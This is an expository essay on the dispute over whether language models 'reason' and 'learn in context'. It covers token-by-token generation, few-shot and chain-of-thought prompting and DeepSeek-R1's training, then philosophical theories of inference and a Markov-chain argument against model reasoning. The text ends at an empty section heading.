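# Do language models reason, and do they learn in context? The dispute over two words

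## How language models produce text and where the two terms came from

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Researchers and companies often describe what these models do with two borrowed words. They say a model "reasons" when it writes out intermediate steps before giving an answer, and "learns in context" when a few examples placed before a question change its answer. Critics of both usages doubt that the process behind the text is close enough to reasoning or learning to deserve the name. Whether they are right depends partly on how a model produces its text.

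### One token at a time

Language models process and produce text as tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands. A model's context is all the text available to it at a given moment, including what it has already produced. The context has a maximum length, which was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Current models have far higher limits.

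A language model produces text using two sets of numbers, called weights and activations. The weights, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion, are set during training. The model processes a large body of text (300 billion tokens in GPT-3's case), and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The weights stay fixed after training ends. The model computes the activations from the weights and the context each time it runs, so they change with the context.

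A forward pass is one run of the text through the model. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) illustrates the process with the prompt "The cat", which is treated here as two tokens, one per word. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3) and adds information about the token's position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention step, which brings information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This distribution, p(next token | context), is the output of the forward pass, and the next token has yet to be chosen from it.

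Suppose that for "The cat" the distribution gives 0.20 to "sat", 0.15 to "was" and 0.08 to "is", with the rest spread over the other tokens. A simple procedure outside the network then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. If it picks "sat", the software adds "sat" to the context. The same weights then process "The cat sat", producing new activations and a new distribution, perhaps with 0.55 on "on". The software picks "on", adds it, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

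Højer points out that, because of this loop, it makes no difference under greedy decoding whether the model or the user wrote a given word. If "sat" is the top choice after "The cat", then a user who types "The cat" and a user who types "The cat sat" end up with the same text. In practice the software keeps the activations for earlier tokens to save time, but recomputing them from the text would give the same numbers. With sampling, any step can produce a different token, so the same prompt can lead to quite different texts.

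Small changes to the context can change the probabilities considerably. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words as the next token. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. On a logarithmic scale where zero means no lean and negative numbers mean a lean towards male words, the average was −1.11. When they inserted the word "competent" before the occupation, the average went to −2.14, with no change to the weights. Examples in a prompt, and intermediate steps written before an answer, affect the output in the same way, by adding to the context.

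### "In-context learning"

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid this, and pointed out that people can often do a new language task after a brief instruction or a couple of demonstrations. So they put the instruction or demonstrations into the prompt and had GPT-3 continue the text. They called this "few-shot" when the prompt held several demonstrations (typically 10 to 100), "one-shot" when it held one, and "zero-shot" when it held only an instruction.

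One prompt tested whether GPT-3 could use made-up words. It contained a definition of a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania, a request for a sentence using the word, and a human-written answer about seeing some very cute whatpus on a trip to Africa. Next came a definition of "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, with the same request. GPT-3 responded with a sentence about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles".

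To name what happens in such cases, the researchers took over a picture from meta-learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning how to learn. The picture has two loops. The outer loop is training, which changes the weights over a huge range of text. Some of that text contains small tasks that repeat within a single document, so that predicting the later items gets easier for a model that can make use of the earlier ones. The inner loop is whatever the model does with those earlier items within the forward pass. "In-context learning" was their term for the inner loop. (Neither loop is the one that feeds each new token back into the context.)

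Later accounts keep the two loops but don't all assign them the same way. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) still places training in the outer loop and adaptation to the prompt in the inner one. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of compositionality in language and neural networks, does the same and adds that the inner process may work quite differently from the training algorithm that produced it, with another learning rate or another way of updating. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, the pretrained model is the inner loop and the examples guide the outer one. All three agree that the examples do not change the model's weights.

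Brown and colleagues explained in a footnote that their terms "are intended to remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch when it runs or recognises patterns from its training. In discussing the paper's limitations, they described a spectrum that runs from identifying a task whose examples closely match something in the training text to picking up a new skill. They thought that translation must be learned in training, since a few dozen sentence pairs cannot teach a language, but that unscrambling words and using invented ones seemed especially likely to be learned when the model runs. They added that it is also unclear how much people learn from scratch and how much they draw from earlier demonstrations.

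The farduddle prompt shows why outputs alone can't easily settle the question. The model can only have got the word's meaning from the prompt, but a definition followed by a sample sentence is a common pattern in dictionaries and vocabulary exercises, and a model trained on much of the web has met it many times. Test scores are ambiguous in the same way. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 was right 14.4% of the time with no examples and 41.5% with many. A few dozen question-and-answer pairs can hardly teach the facts needed to answer the other questions, but they can show what sort of answer the test counts as correct. GPT-3's developers suggested that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model.

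The title omits the footnote's caution and calls language models "learners", and later usage has mostly followed the title. The term has also widened. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) counts the zero-shot case as in-context learning, though the prompt then contains no examples, so the word "learning" has even less to refer to.

### "Reasoning"

The second term grew out of the first. Few-shot prompts worked poorly on problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added intermediate steps between the question and answer in each example. In the best-known example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only the answer, 11. Theirs first states that two cans of three make six balls, and that 5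 + 6 = 11.

The model was given a question about how many apples a cafeteria had after starting with 23, using 20 and buying 6 more. After an example that gave only the answer, it answered 27. After an example that showed the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. With eight worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the largest version of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights, more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they gave only an answer. On single-step problems, the worked examples improved scores very little or lowered them.

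Researchers had already gotten models to write intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues credited Ling and co-workers, who trained a model in 2017 to solve algebra problems by writing out rationales, and Nye and co-workers, who in 2021 had models predict the results of computer programs line by line. Nye's group called the intermediate text a "scratchpad". Wei and colleagues granted that the text "resembles a solution", but preferred "chain of thought" because it conveys that the text imitates a person's step-by-step thinking, and because solutions and explanations usually come after the answer. They chose the name to describe this resemblance and did not offer it as a finding about the network.

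Wei et al. wrote in their discussion that although a chain of thought emulates human thought processes, "this does not answer whether the neural network is actually 'reasoning'", and they left the question open. Yet their title, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, uses the word without quotation marks, and "elicits" implies that the ability was already there and needed only the right prompt. Huang and Chang (2022) quoted the caveat in their survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, noted that the literature had no clear definition of reasoning in language models, and attached a similar warning to their own use of the word. Højer is more critical of the years that followed, when, in his view, "reasoning" came to refer to the format of a model's output, whatever process produced it.

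### Reasoning models

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it announced in *A new series of reasoning models for solving hard problems* (2024) as the first of a series of models that spend more time thinking before they respond, "much like a person would". Users no longer had to put worked examples in the prompt to get a chain of thought, because the model produced a long one by default, though OpenAI showed them only a summary. In a longer post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong high-school students, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. By 2025, as Højer notes, Anthropic and Alibaba were also selling their leading systems as reasoning models. "Reasoning" had become the name of a product category, and some critics saw the name as a case of what the computer scientist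 Drew McDermott had called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976.

OpenAI disclosed only that it had used reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with an ordinary language model and a template that called for a chain of thought between two markers, followed by an answer. For each question, mostly in mathematics, programming or logic, the model sampled 16 complete outputs. A rule-based check separately rewarded a correct final answer and keeping to the format. Nothing rewarded or penalised the steps in the chain of thought.

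The algorithm then scored each output against the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's own and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers were correct and all kept to the format, each correct output scored about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusted the weights to make the tokens of high-scoring outputs more probable and those of low-scoring outputs less probable, while keeping each update small. If all 16 were right, or all were wrong, no output scored higher than the others. Over 10,400 rounds of training, the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in them, which DeepSeek took as a sign of a new pattern of reasoning.

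R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. So for R1, its main release, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-sounding style. It also added a reward for staying in one language, even though its own tests showed that this slightly lowered performance. Later stages added general writing tasks and rewards for being helpful and harmless. Readers who take the tone of a chain of thought as evidence need to know that R1 sounds like a person thinking aloud partly because the engineers selected that style.

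Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so few people would object to calling it learning in the machine-learning sense. After this training, a reasoning model still answers questions the way any other language model does, with one forward pass per token, but it generates many more tokens before it gets to the answer.

### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments about the two terms often mix up questions about what the words mean, how the models work and how reliable they are. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about what something must do to count as reasoning, and no measurement of a model can settle that question because it is a matter of definition. Researchers can study how a model gets from prompt to answer through experiments on its activations and on the text it generates. Testers can measure how often the answer is right, and whether it stays right when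 irrelevant details of the problem change, without taking a position on the other two questions.

The researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) show how easily people move from one to another. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, keeps them separate. He wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute mentions AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structure, which seems to work although nobody can say exactly which statistical associations it relies on. She still cares about mechanism, because a model that is right for the right reasons is easier to trust where its answers are hard to check. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than how they do it. But he also told the magazine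 that "the model is reasoning like a human would", a claim about mechanism that exam scores and even correct proofs cannot establish on their own. Højer instead starts from the mechanism and argues about whether it counts as reasoning, so the strength of his argument depends on his definition of the word.

In-context learning raises the same kinds of question. One is about the word, and asks whether "learning" requires a lasting change. Another is about mechanism, and asks whether the model recognises a task or acquires a new one, which Brown and colleagues left open in their footnote. Reliability is a separate problem, and it was a serious one for GPT-3. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the examples in the prompt moved GPT-3's accuracy on a standard sentiment test from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%.

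## What philosophers and psychologists require of reasoning

Philosophers often test their definitions of reasoning on ordinary examples. In one, from Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012), a man wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. He concludes that the streets are wet, and chooses his shoes accordingly. His first two thoughts are the premises and the third is the conclusion. Logicians call this pattern (if p, then q; p; so q) modus ponens. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, use the same example for a rival theory.

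Both sides agree that the man reasons, but they disagree about why it counts as reasoning, and therefore about whether toddlers, dogs, eyes and computers reason. The usual word in this literature is "inference", and Millière and Buckner note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that many philosophers use it interchangeably with "reasoning". In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), Boghossian distinguishes an inference, which is a movement of thought, from an argument, which is just a set of statements. If the three statements about the rain are in a book that nobody opens, there is an argument but no inference.

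### The taking condition

One thought can cause another without the thinker inferring anything. Boghossian imagines a habitual depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and is then reminded of how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought regularly and directly causes the second, but he does not conclude from his own fun that the world is full of suffering. Psychologists would call this step an association because it rests on a learned link between two thoughts, not on a rule or a reason.

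Boghossian thinks the depressive's step isn't an inference, because the depressive doesn't regard his fun as evidence of suffering. The logician Gottlob Frege had already identified this missing element, and Boghossian makes it a requirement, the "Taking Condition": a person infers only if he takes his premises to support his conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. The man in the example has to regard last night's rain as a reason to think the streets are wet, and that has to be why he thinks they are. If he is wrong about the support, he is still reasoning, but badly.

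Boghossian adds two arguments for the condition. First, a mathematician should be troubled to hear that her conclusion doesn't strictly follow from her premises, but a scientist who meant only to show that something is likely need not be. The difference seems to lie in how each takes the premises to support the conclusion. Second, nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but an ordinary person cannot take it to follow without the proof.

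### What a person does and what a part of the person does

The condition also reflects Boghossian's view that reasoning is something a person does. A person doesn't perform his digestion, and nobody blames him directly when it goes badly. Philosophers call such processes sub-personal, because they go on in a part of the person, and they call deciding or concluding personal-level. Since Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s, scientists have spoken of unconscious "inferences" by which the visual system produces a three-dimensional scene from the light that reaches the eyes. Boghossian considers these sub-personal and does not count them as reasoning.

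Reasoning doesn't have to be slow or effortful. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes System 1, which is fast and automatic, from System 2, which is slow and takes concentration. Boghossian places the man's inference about the streets at "System 1.5", because it is quick and nearly effortless, but the man is aware of it and it is his own doing.

In the 2018 paper, Boghossian restricts inference to people because he wants a notion of it that is useful in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. In that field, an inference makes the premises a person's reason for the conclusion. The reason can be good or bad, and others can hold the person responsible for it. This excludes the visual system, animals and machines. He writes that when a machine computes something badly, people may hold its designers, builders or users responsible, but not the machine. He says that he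 is choosing a subject ("It's up to us to say what we're interested in"), so a psychologist with other interests could draw the boundary elsewhere without contradicting him.

### The Tortoise's regress

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", that makes trouble for any account like this one. The Tortoise accepts two premises and asks Achilles why he must accept the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise writes it down and asks again. With the rain, the list would go like this:

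1. Rain fell during the night.
2. If rain fell during the night, the streets are wet.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, the streets are wet.
4. If 1, 2 and 3 are true, the streets are wet.

Each new line is another premise, and each larger set of premises needs another line to connect it to the conclusion. The list therefore never ends, and the Tortoise never concludes that the streets are wet.

Line 3 looks like what the man "takes" to be the case. But if taking is just believing line 3 and using it as a premise, the taking condition applies again to the longer list of premises, and so on without end, so nobody could ever infer anything. Boghossian therefore looked for another account of taking. One candidate was that the man follows a rule, modus ponens, without believing anything about it. But someone who follows the rule of answering every email immediately has to know what the rule requires, notice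 that an email has arrived, and conclude that she must answer it. That is an inference, so inferring would require following a rule, which would require inferring. In 2012 Boghossian accepted that rule-following could not be explained in simpler terms.

By 2018 Boghossian thought he could stop the regress. In his view, taking can start from an intuition, a vivid impression that whenever premises of this form are true, so is the conclusion, and an intuition needs no earlier inference. Taking can also guide a person without a further inference, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left simply hits one when it does. In quick cases such as the rain, the taking is tacit, in the way that someone can follow the rules for starting up a phone long after they have stopped thinking about them.

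Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, is not convinced by the tennis player example, because the player also has to believe that the ball is coming to his left. Together, the intention and the belief have the form of an inference: if it comes to my left, I'll hit a backhand; it is coming to my left; so I'll hit a backhand. Smithies grants that this doesn't prove Boghossian's idea incoherent, but it does remove his clearest example of a conditional state that guides someone without inference.

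### Is the condition too strong?

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, object that a child or an animal may be able to reason without a concept of support. They also ask what would make the taking itself rational. If a detective takes it that fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it, she has presumably inferred this from something more general about fingerprints, and the regress starts again.

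Boghossian argues for the condition by saying that nobody can jump from the axioms to Fermat's Last Theorem because nobody can directly take the axioms to support it. McHugh and Way reply that the inability to take the axioms this way also needs explaining, and that whatever explains it may well explain why nobody can make the jump, without any mention of taking. In response to the case of the mathematician and the scientist, they say that people can also reason with no view on whether their premises prove the conclusion or only make it likely.

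McHugh and Way keep a weaker requirement. Someone who says "My horoscope promised great things, so I'll pass the test, but horoscopes are no evidence of that" is irrational. So a person who infers is committed to his premises supporting his conclusion, in the sense that his inference is defensible only if they do, but he need not have any thought about whether they do.

Smithies adds cases that the condition seems to get wrong. A toddler hears the front door and says "Dada!" A man goes to bed wondering whether his friend will cancel a bike ride because of the forecast, and wakes up knowing the friend will. Both seem to know something, and it's hard to explain how unless they inferred it. Boghossian has a partial answer, since he thinks children acquire a simple notion of "follows from" at around three or four, but that doesn't help with a toddler who has only a few words.

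Smithies also argues that the condition fails to separate inference from association, which is the task Boghossian introduced it for. Suppose the depressive does take his fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and this combination of thoughts makes him believe, by association, that he is the King of Spain. He hasn't inferred that belief. If the same combination can also produce, by association, the belief that the world is full of suffering, then he meets the condition without making an inference. The example doesn't refute Boghossian, because he offers the condition as necessary, not sufficient, and had already conceded in a footnote that the taking must cause the conclusion "in the right way". But it does support McHugh and Way's point that an account of "the right way" may be enough to separate inference from association without the taking.

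Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, outlines a possible middle position, in which both people and other animals could have an unreflective kind of taking.

### Reasons as commitments

The American philosopher Robert Brandom, whose main work on the subject is *Making It Explicit* (1994), treats reasoning as a social practice. On his view, a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment. The speaker allows others to rely on the claim and takes responsibility for defending it if challenged. The others keep score of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to say.

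If the man tells a neighbour that the streets are wet because it rained, he commits himself to both claims and to whatever follows from them. If she answers that the rain missed their side of town, he has to dispute this, find other grounds or withdraw the claim. A parrot trained to squawk "It's wet" at wet streets commits itself to nothing, because it can't give a reason for the claim or use it as a reason for anything else. This sense of commitment is stronger than McHugh and Way's, which concerns only what would make the man's inference defensible and applies even when he reasons alone.

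Smithies accepts that adults take part in what he calls "the game of giving and asking for reasons", but thinks most inference happens outside it. He argues that toddlers and dogs act for reasons, though nobody holds them to account. Boghossian objects to a different claim, that a person's reasons are whatever he would cite if asked. What a person would say can be very good evidence of his reason, but saying it can't make it his reason, because the reason had to be at work when he drew the conclusion. People sometimes act for one reason and sincerely report another. This may not matter much for Brandom's purposes, since a speaker is answerable for the reasons he gives whatever went on in his head.

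### Bare inferential transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want a definition that psychologists can use, and they start from evidence that people draw some conclusions without being aware of it. In a 2012 study by Reverberi and co-workers, participants saw a sentence of the form "if p, then q" for 2.5 seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for 50 milliseconds between two masking images, too briefly for participants to notice it consciously. Flashing p made q come to mind more readily, but flashing q did not have the same effect on p. An ordinary association between p and q should work in both directions, so the result suggests that participants followed modus ponens unconsciously.

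Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call such a step a bare inferential transition. A step from one mental state to another qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- Both states are "discursive", which means that they have parts that fit together like the words of a sentence. A picture of a banana is not discursive, because it can be cut up anywhere and each piece will still show some of the scene.
- The system has a built-in rule, and the two states fit the rule because of how their parts are arranged.
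- Nothing else intervenes to cause the step, such as a blow to the head.

A rule is built into a system if, whenever a state fits the rule's "if" part, the system produces a state that fits its "then" part, unless something at a lower level, such as a memory limit or an injury, prevents it. The man has the thoughts "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet", their arrangement fits the "if" part of modus ponens, and he gets the thought "the streets are wet". He doesn't need to believe the rule or have it written anywhere in his mind. The rule describes how his mind works, so it never appears on the Tortoise's list.

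The definition also has testable consequences. Someone who learns that bananas are really red will normally stop inferring that a banana is yellow. Giving someone reasons doesn't break an association in this way. To weaken it, an experimenter has to repeatedly present one item without the other.

The rule does not have to be a good one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether the mind's logic is "normatively respectable". A mind might have a built-in rule that leads from "if p, then q" and "q" to "p", a fallacy called affirming the consequent. It would conclude from wet streets that it had rained, even if a street-cleaning truck had just gone by. But the rule applies to any subject matter and depends only on the arrangement of the parts, so the step meets all three conditions and counts as inference. Millière and Buckner describe the rule used in inference as geared towards preserving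 truth, which is stricter than the original definition.

By contrast, a mind with a built-in step straight from "it rained" to "the streets are wet" would usually be right, but that step would not count as inference, because the rule it follows is about rain and streets and is not a logical one. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, someone who goes from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" has inferred the second thought from the first only if he also had the thought that red things are coloured; otherwise he has made an association. They acknowledge that some researchers doubt whether thoughts have sentence-like parts at all.

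They do not entirely reject the idea that a reasoner takes the premises to support the conclusion. A logician who rejects modus ponens may still have the rule built into her mind, and will draw the conclusion while disapproving of the step. Someone who would be willing to think "it rained, *therefore* the streets are wet" makes what they call a rich inferential transition, and takes the premises to support the conclusion in a fuller sense. Neither kind of inference has to be conscious.

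### Content-specific and content-general computation

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) draws a distinction that doesn't depend on sentence-like thoughts. A computation is content-specific if it takes particular inputs directly to particular outputs. For example, a basic image-recognition network learns to output "train" for one set of pictures and "cherry" for another, and what it has learned about trains is almost no help in recognizing cherries. A content-general computation (Shea's own term is "non-content-specific") applies the same principle to all its inputs, whatever they are about.

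Someone who has seen hundreds of wet streets after rainy nights may simply have learned to expect wet streets after rain, a habit specific to that subject. Someone who applies modus ponens can also draw conclusions about things he knows nothing about. Boghossian gives the example of a Malament-Hogarth space-time, an object in theoretical physics. A reader who is told that x is a Malament-Hogarth space-time, and that if it is, it has no Cauchy surface, can conclude that x has no Cauchy surface without understanding either term. Both people form the same belief about the streets after rain, so the difference between them shows only when the subject changes.

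Shea's distinction concerns the patterns of activation across a layer that represent things such as trains, and how the network gets from one pattern to the next. It doesn't apply to the network's arithmetic, which is all general in the sense that every layer multiplies and adds numbers in the same way for every input. Shea also sees an advantage in content-specific computation, which takes a great deal of training but is quick once learned. He thinks human thought combines the two kinds.

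Shea's paper is about kinds of computation and does not define reasoning. Millière and Buckner use his distinction to separate reasoning from association. They also describe evidence that people would fail a strict version of this test, which would disqualify any reasoner whose performance depended on the subject matter. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. They also do better on a well-known logic puzzle when it is about catching underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers.

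### Buckner's lower bound

Cameron Buckner's paper "Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds" sets a lower standard, meant to include animals without language. It won the American Philosophical Association's 2018 Article Prize for showing that many species exercise "executive control" over their decisions, according to Kever in *UH Philosopher Recognized for Work on Animals and Rational Thought*. As Millière and Buckner summarise the paper, an animal can infer what to do by judging how similar its situation is to other situations. The representations it compares may be more like maps or models than sentences, and its rules of thumb need only suit its environment.

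A lioness hunting a herd she has never seen might chase one animal because its movement and its distance from the rest resemble those of animals she has caught. On Buckner's view, this could be an inference even though she has no premise of the form "if p, then q". A dog that has slipped on wet streets and walks cautiously after a night of rain might also be making an inference, provided that it is sensitive to the relevant similarities and isn't just repeating a fixed response.

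Flexibility separates these cases from a reflex. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith, whose examples Boghossian discusses, contrasts a frog with a bird, the piping plover. The frog will swallow a metal pellet rolled past it as if the pellet were a fly, and then do the same with the next one. The plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal that has proved harmless. Kornblith calls the plover's behaviour reasoning because it involves representations that interact based on their content. Boghossian replies that the depressive's thoughts do this too, so a lower bound also needs a way to exclude associations. Buckner looks for one in how the comparison generalises to new cases.

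### Definitions in surveys of AI research

AI researchers usually work with looser definitions. Huang and Chang first describe reasoning as a cognitive process that uses "evidence, arguments, and logic" to reach conclusions or judgments. A page later they call it thinking about something "in a logical and systematic way", using evidence and past experience. They then divide it into formal reasoning, which follows rules, and informal reasoning, which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. They say that researchers writing about language models usually mean informal reasoning, often without saying so, even though informal reasoning need not be systematic.

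Their survey focuses on "informal deductive reasoning", in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. This guarantee fits awkwardly with their remark that informal reasoning may be less reliable. They also include induction, which generalises from observations, and abduction, which looks for the best explanation. They would count it as abduction if the man sees wet streets and concludes that it probably rained. The same step would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent if he meant it as a deduction. We can tell which he is doing only if we know how he takes the wet streets to support his conclusion, and Boghossian's condition concerns facts of this kind.

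These definitions mostly classify problems by the relation between premises and conclusion. They leave out what has to happen between the two, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum specify, and who has to do it, which Boghossian specifies. A correct answer with plausible steps can therefore satisfy a survey's definition without showing whether the philosophers' criteria are met.

These philosophers had people or animals in mind, except for Shea, who was analysing artificial neural networks. To apply the stricter criteria to a language model, a researcher would first have to decide what stands in for the person: a single forward pass, the whole loop that produces an answer, or the model over a long conversation. Each criterion also requires different evidence.

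| Criterion | What it demands | What one would have to observe in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Taking condition | The reasoner takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason | A belief-like state, belonging to the model as a whole, that represents the support; the conclusion changes when researchers alter that state |
| Commitments | The speaker is answerable to others for claims and for what follows from them | The model keeps track of its claims, defends or withdraws them when challenged, and has a standing that lets others hold it to them |
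| Bare inferential transition | A built-in formal rule, good or bad, acts on states with sentence-like parts | Activations with such parts, and a step that depends on their arrangement and fails only when something interferes |
| Content-general computation | One procedure handles inputs whatever they are about | The same internal procedure at work when familiar subject matter is swapped for unfamiliar or invented terms |
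| Flexible categorisation by similarity | Judgments of relevant similarity guide responses to new situations | Success on new cases that share structure with old ones, produced by a procedure that generalises and not by memorised pairs of inputs and outputs |
| Survey definitions | Evidence, logic or experience leads to a conclusion | Correct or well-supported answers to problems classed as deductive, inductive or abductive, often with written steps |

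## Whether next-token prediction rules reasoning out

Some critics think they can tell that a language model doesn't reason without looking inside it. They argue from the facts, which nearly everyone accepts, that the model calculates probabilities for the next token and was trained to do so. If such an argument works, researchers don't need to make the observations that the philosophers' criteria would require.

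### The model as a Markov chain

Højer gives the most formal argument of this kind. It starts from the Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. In snakes and ladders, for example, where a counter goes next depends on its square and the dice, not on how it got there.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, proved that any model that produces text one token at a time, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum context length, is a Markov chain. The states are the possible contexts. Adding a token moves the chain to a new state, and once the context is full, the oldest token is dropped. Their smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context of at most three tokens, which allows 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 contexts. From "01" the chain can move only to "010" or "011", and from "011", which is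 full, only to "110" or "111". A 14-by-14 table of transition probabilities therefore describes the whole model, and only 28 of its 196 entries can be above zero. In the table for GPT-3, about 10⁹⁶³² entries can be above zero.

Højer describes the model as a Markov kernel, κ, which assigns a probability κ(y | x) to every possible next token y given a context x. Højer calls the kernel implicit because the model calculates these probabilities from its weights in a forward pass, rather than storing them in a table.

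He then argues that training pushes the kernel towards the frequencies in the training text. Neither the training objective nor the architecture forces the model to treat two logically equivalent contexts alike, or to give a valid conclusion a high probability. When a model does so, Højer says, it reproduces a regularity in the text, and its only logic is "the logic of the data". He concludes that language models match statistical patterns and are not genuine reasoners.

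### Measuring how logical a kernel is

Højer proposes two measures of how closely a kernel follows logic. The first, ε, shows how much its predictions change when someone rewords the context without changing the logic. The second, δ, shows how far it falls short of certainty when a rule such as modus ponens dictates the next token. Both are easy to calculate for an invented model and the example of the wet streets:

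| Context | "wet" | "dry" | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it rained, the streets are wet. It rained. So the streets are | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| It rained. If it rained, the streets are wet. So the streets are | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| If it rained, the streets are wet. It rained. Today is Tuesday. So the streets are | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Højer compares two rows by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of outcomes. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each outcome. For the top two rows, that is (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.10. For the top and bottom rows, it is (0.20 + 0.18 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.20. Both ε and δ depend on the worst case. The largest distance is 0.20, so ε is 0.20. The lowest probability for "wet" is 0.70, so δ is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Both would be zero for a perfectly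 logical kernel.

Under greedy decoding, this model would answer "wet" all three times, so a user would not notice a problem. Under sampling, it would give a different answer 30% of the time in the Tuesday version. The measures can therefore reveal a weakness that a test of final answers misses.

A model that outputs "wet" after every context would have an ε of zero, so δ has to cover many examples with different conclusions. If a researcher replaces the rain and the streets with a lamp and a bright room, the logic stays the same but the right answer becomes "bright". A perfect reasoner would then get the worst possible ε unless the researcher translates the answers before comparing them.

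Højer does not think a good score would show reasoning. He writes that the measures would only illustrate how stable the kernel is, and he would attribute even a perfect score of zero on both to regularities in the data. The measures therefore can't settle the dispute for him, and his case against reasoning has to rest on the Markov description itself and what he says about training.

### A theorem prover is a Markov process too

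The Markov description fits too many systems to rule out logical inference. A theorem prover, for example, is a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules. Given "p", "if p then q" and "if q then r", it adds q to its memory, then adds r, and stops. The computer that runs it has a finite memory, so it has a finite number of possible states, and each state determines the next. That makes it a Markov chain in which every transition has a probability of 0 or 1. If being a finite Markov chain ruled out logical inference, it would rule it out for the theorem prover, whose δ for modus ponens is zero.

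Textbooks call Markov chains "memoryless" because the past influences what comes next only through the present state. A chain can still use earlier results if its state records them. The theorem prover's state includes everything it has derived so far, and a language model's state includes every step it has written that still fits in the context.

The table of a Markov chain also omits how the system computes each entry. Zekri and colleagues trained their small model on a sequence of 40 digits in which each new digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was odd or even. One network might add the three digits, while another might have memorised an answer for each of the eight possible combinations. If both got every case right, their tables would be identical for full contexts, but the first network would be using a general procedure and the second what Shea calls content-specific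 computation. GPT-3 can't have memorised its whole table, because its few hundred billion tokens of training text cover almost none of it. It has to generalise somehow, but the kernel description doesn't specify whether it does so by anything like a logical rule.

Højer's argument is stronger on guarantees. Programmers build rules such as modus ponens into a theorem prover, whereas a language model has them only if training produces them. The lack of a guarantee matters to anyone who relies on the model's answers, but it doesn't show that training has failed to produce the rules. "The logic of the data" would also describe what a student learns from a logic textbook, and we don't usually say that the student can't reason because the logic came from a book.

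### An answer that looks like an explanation

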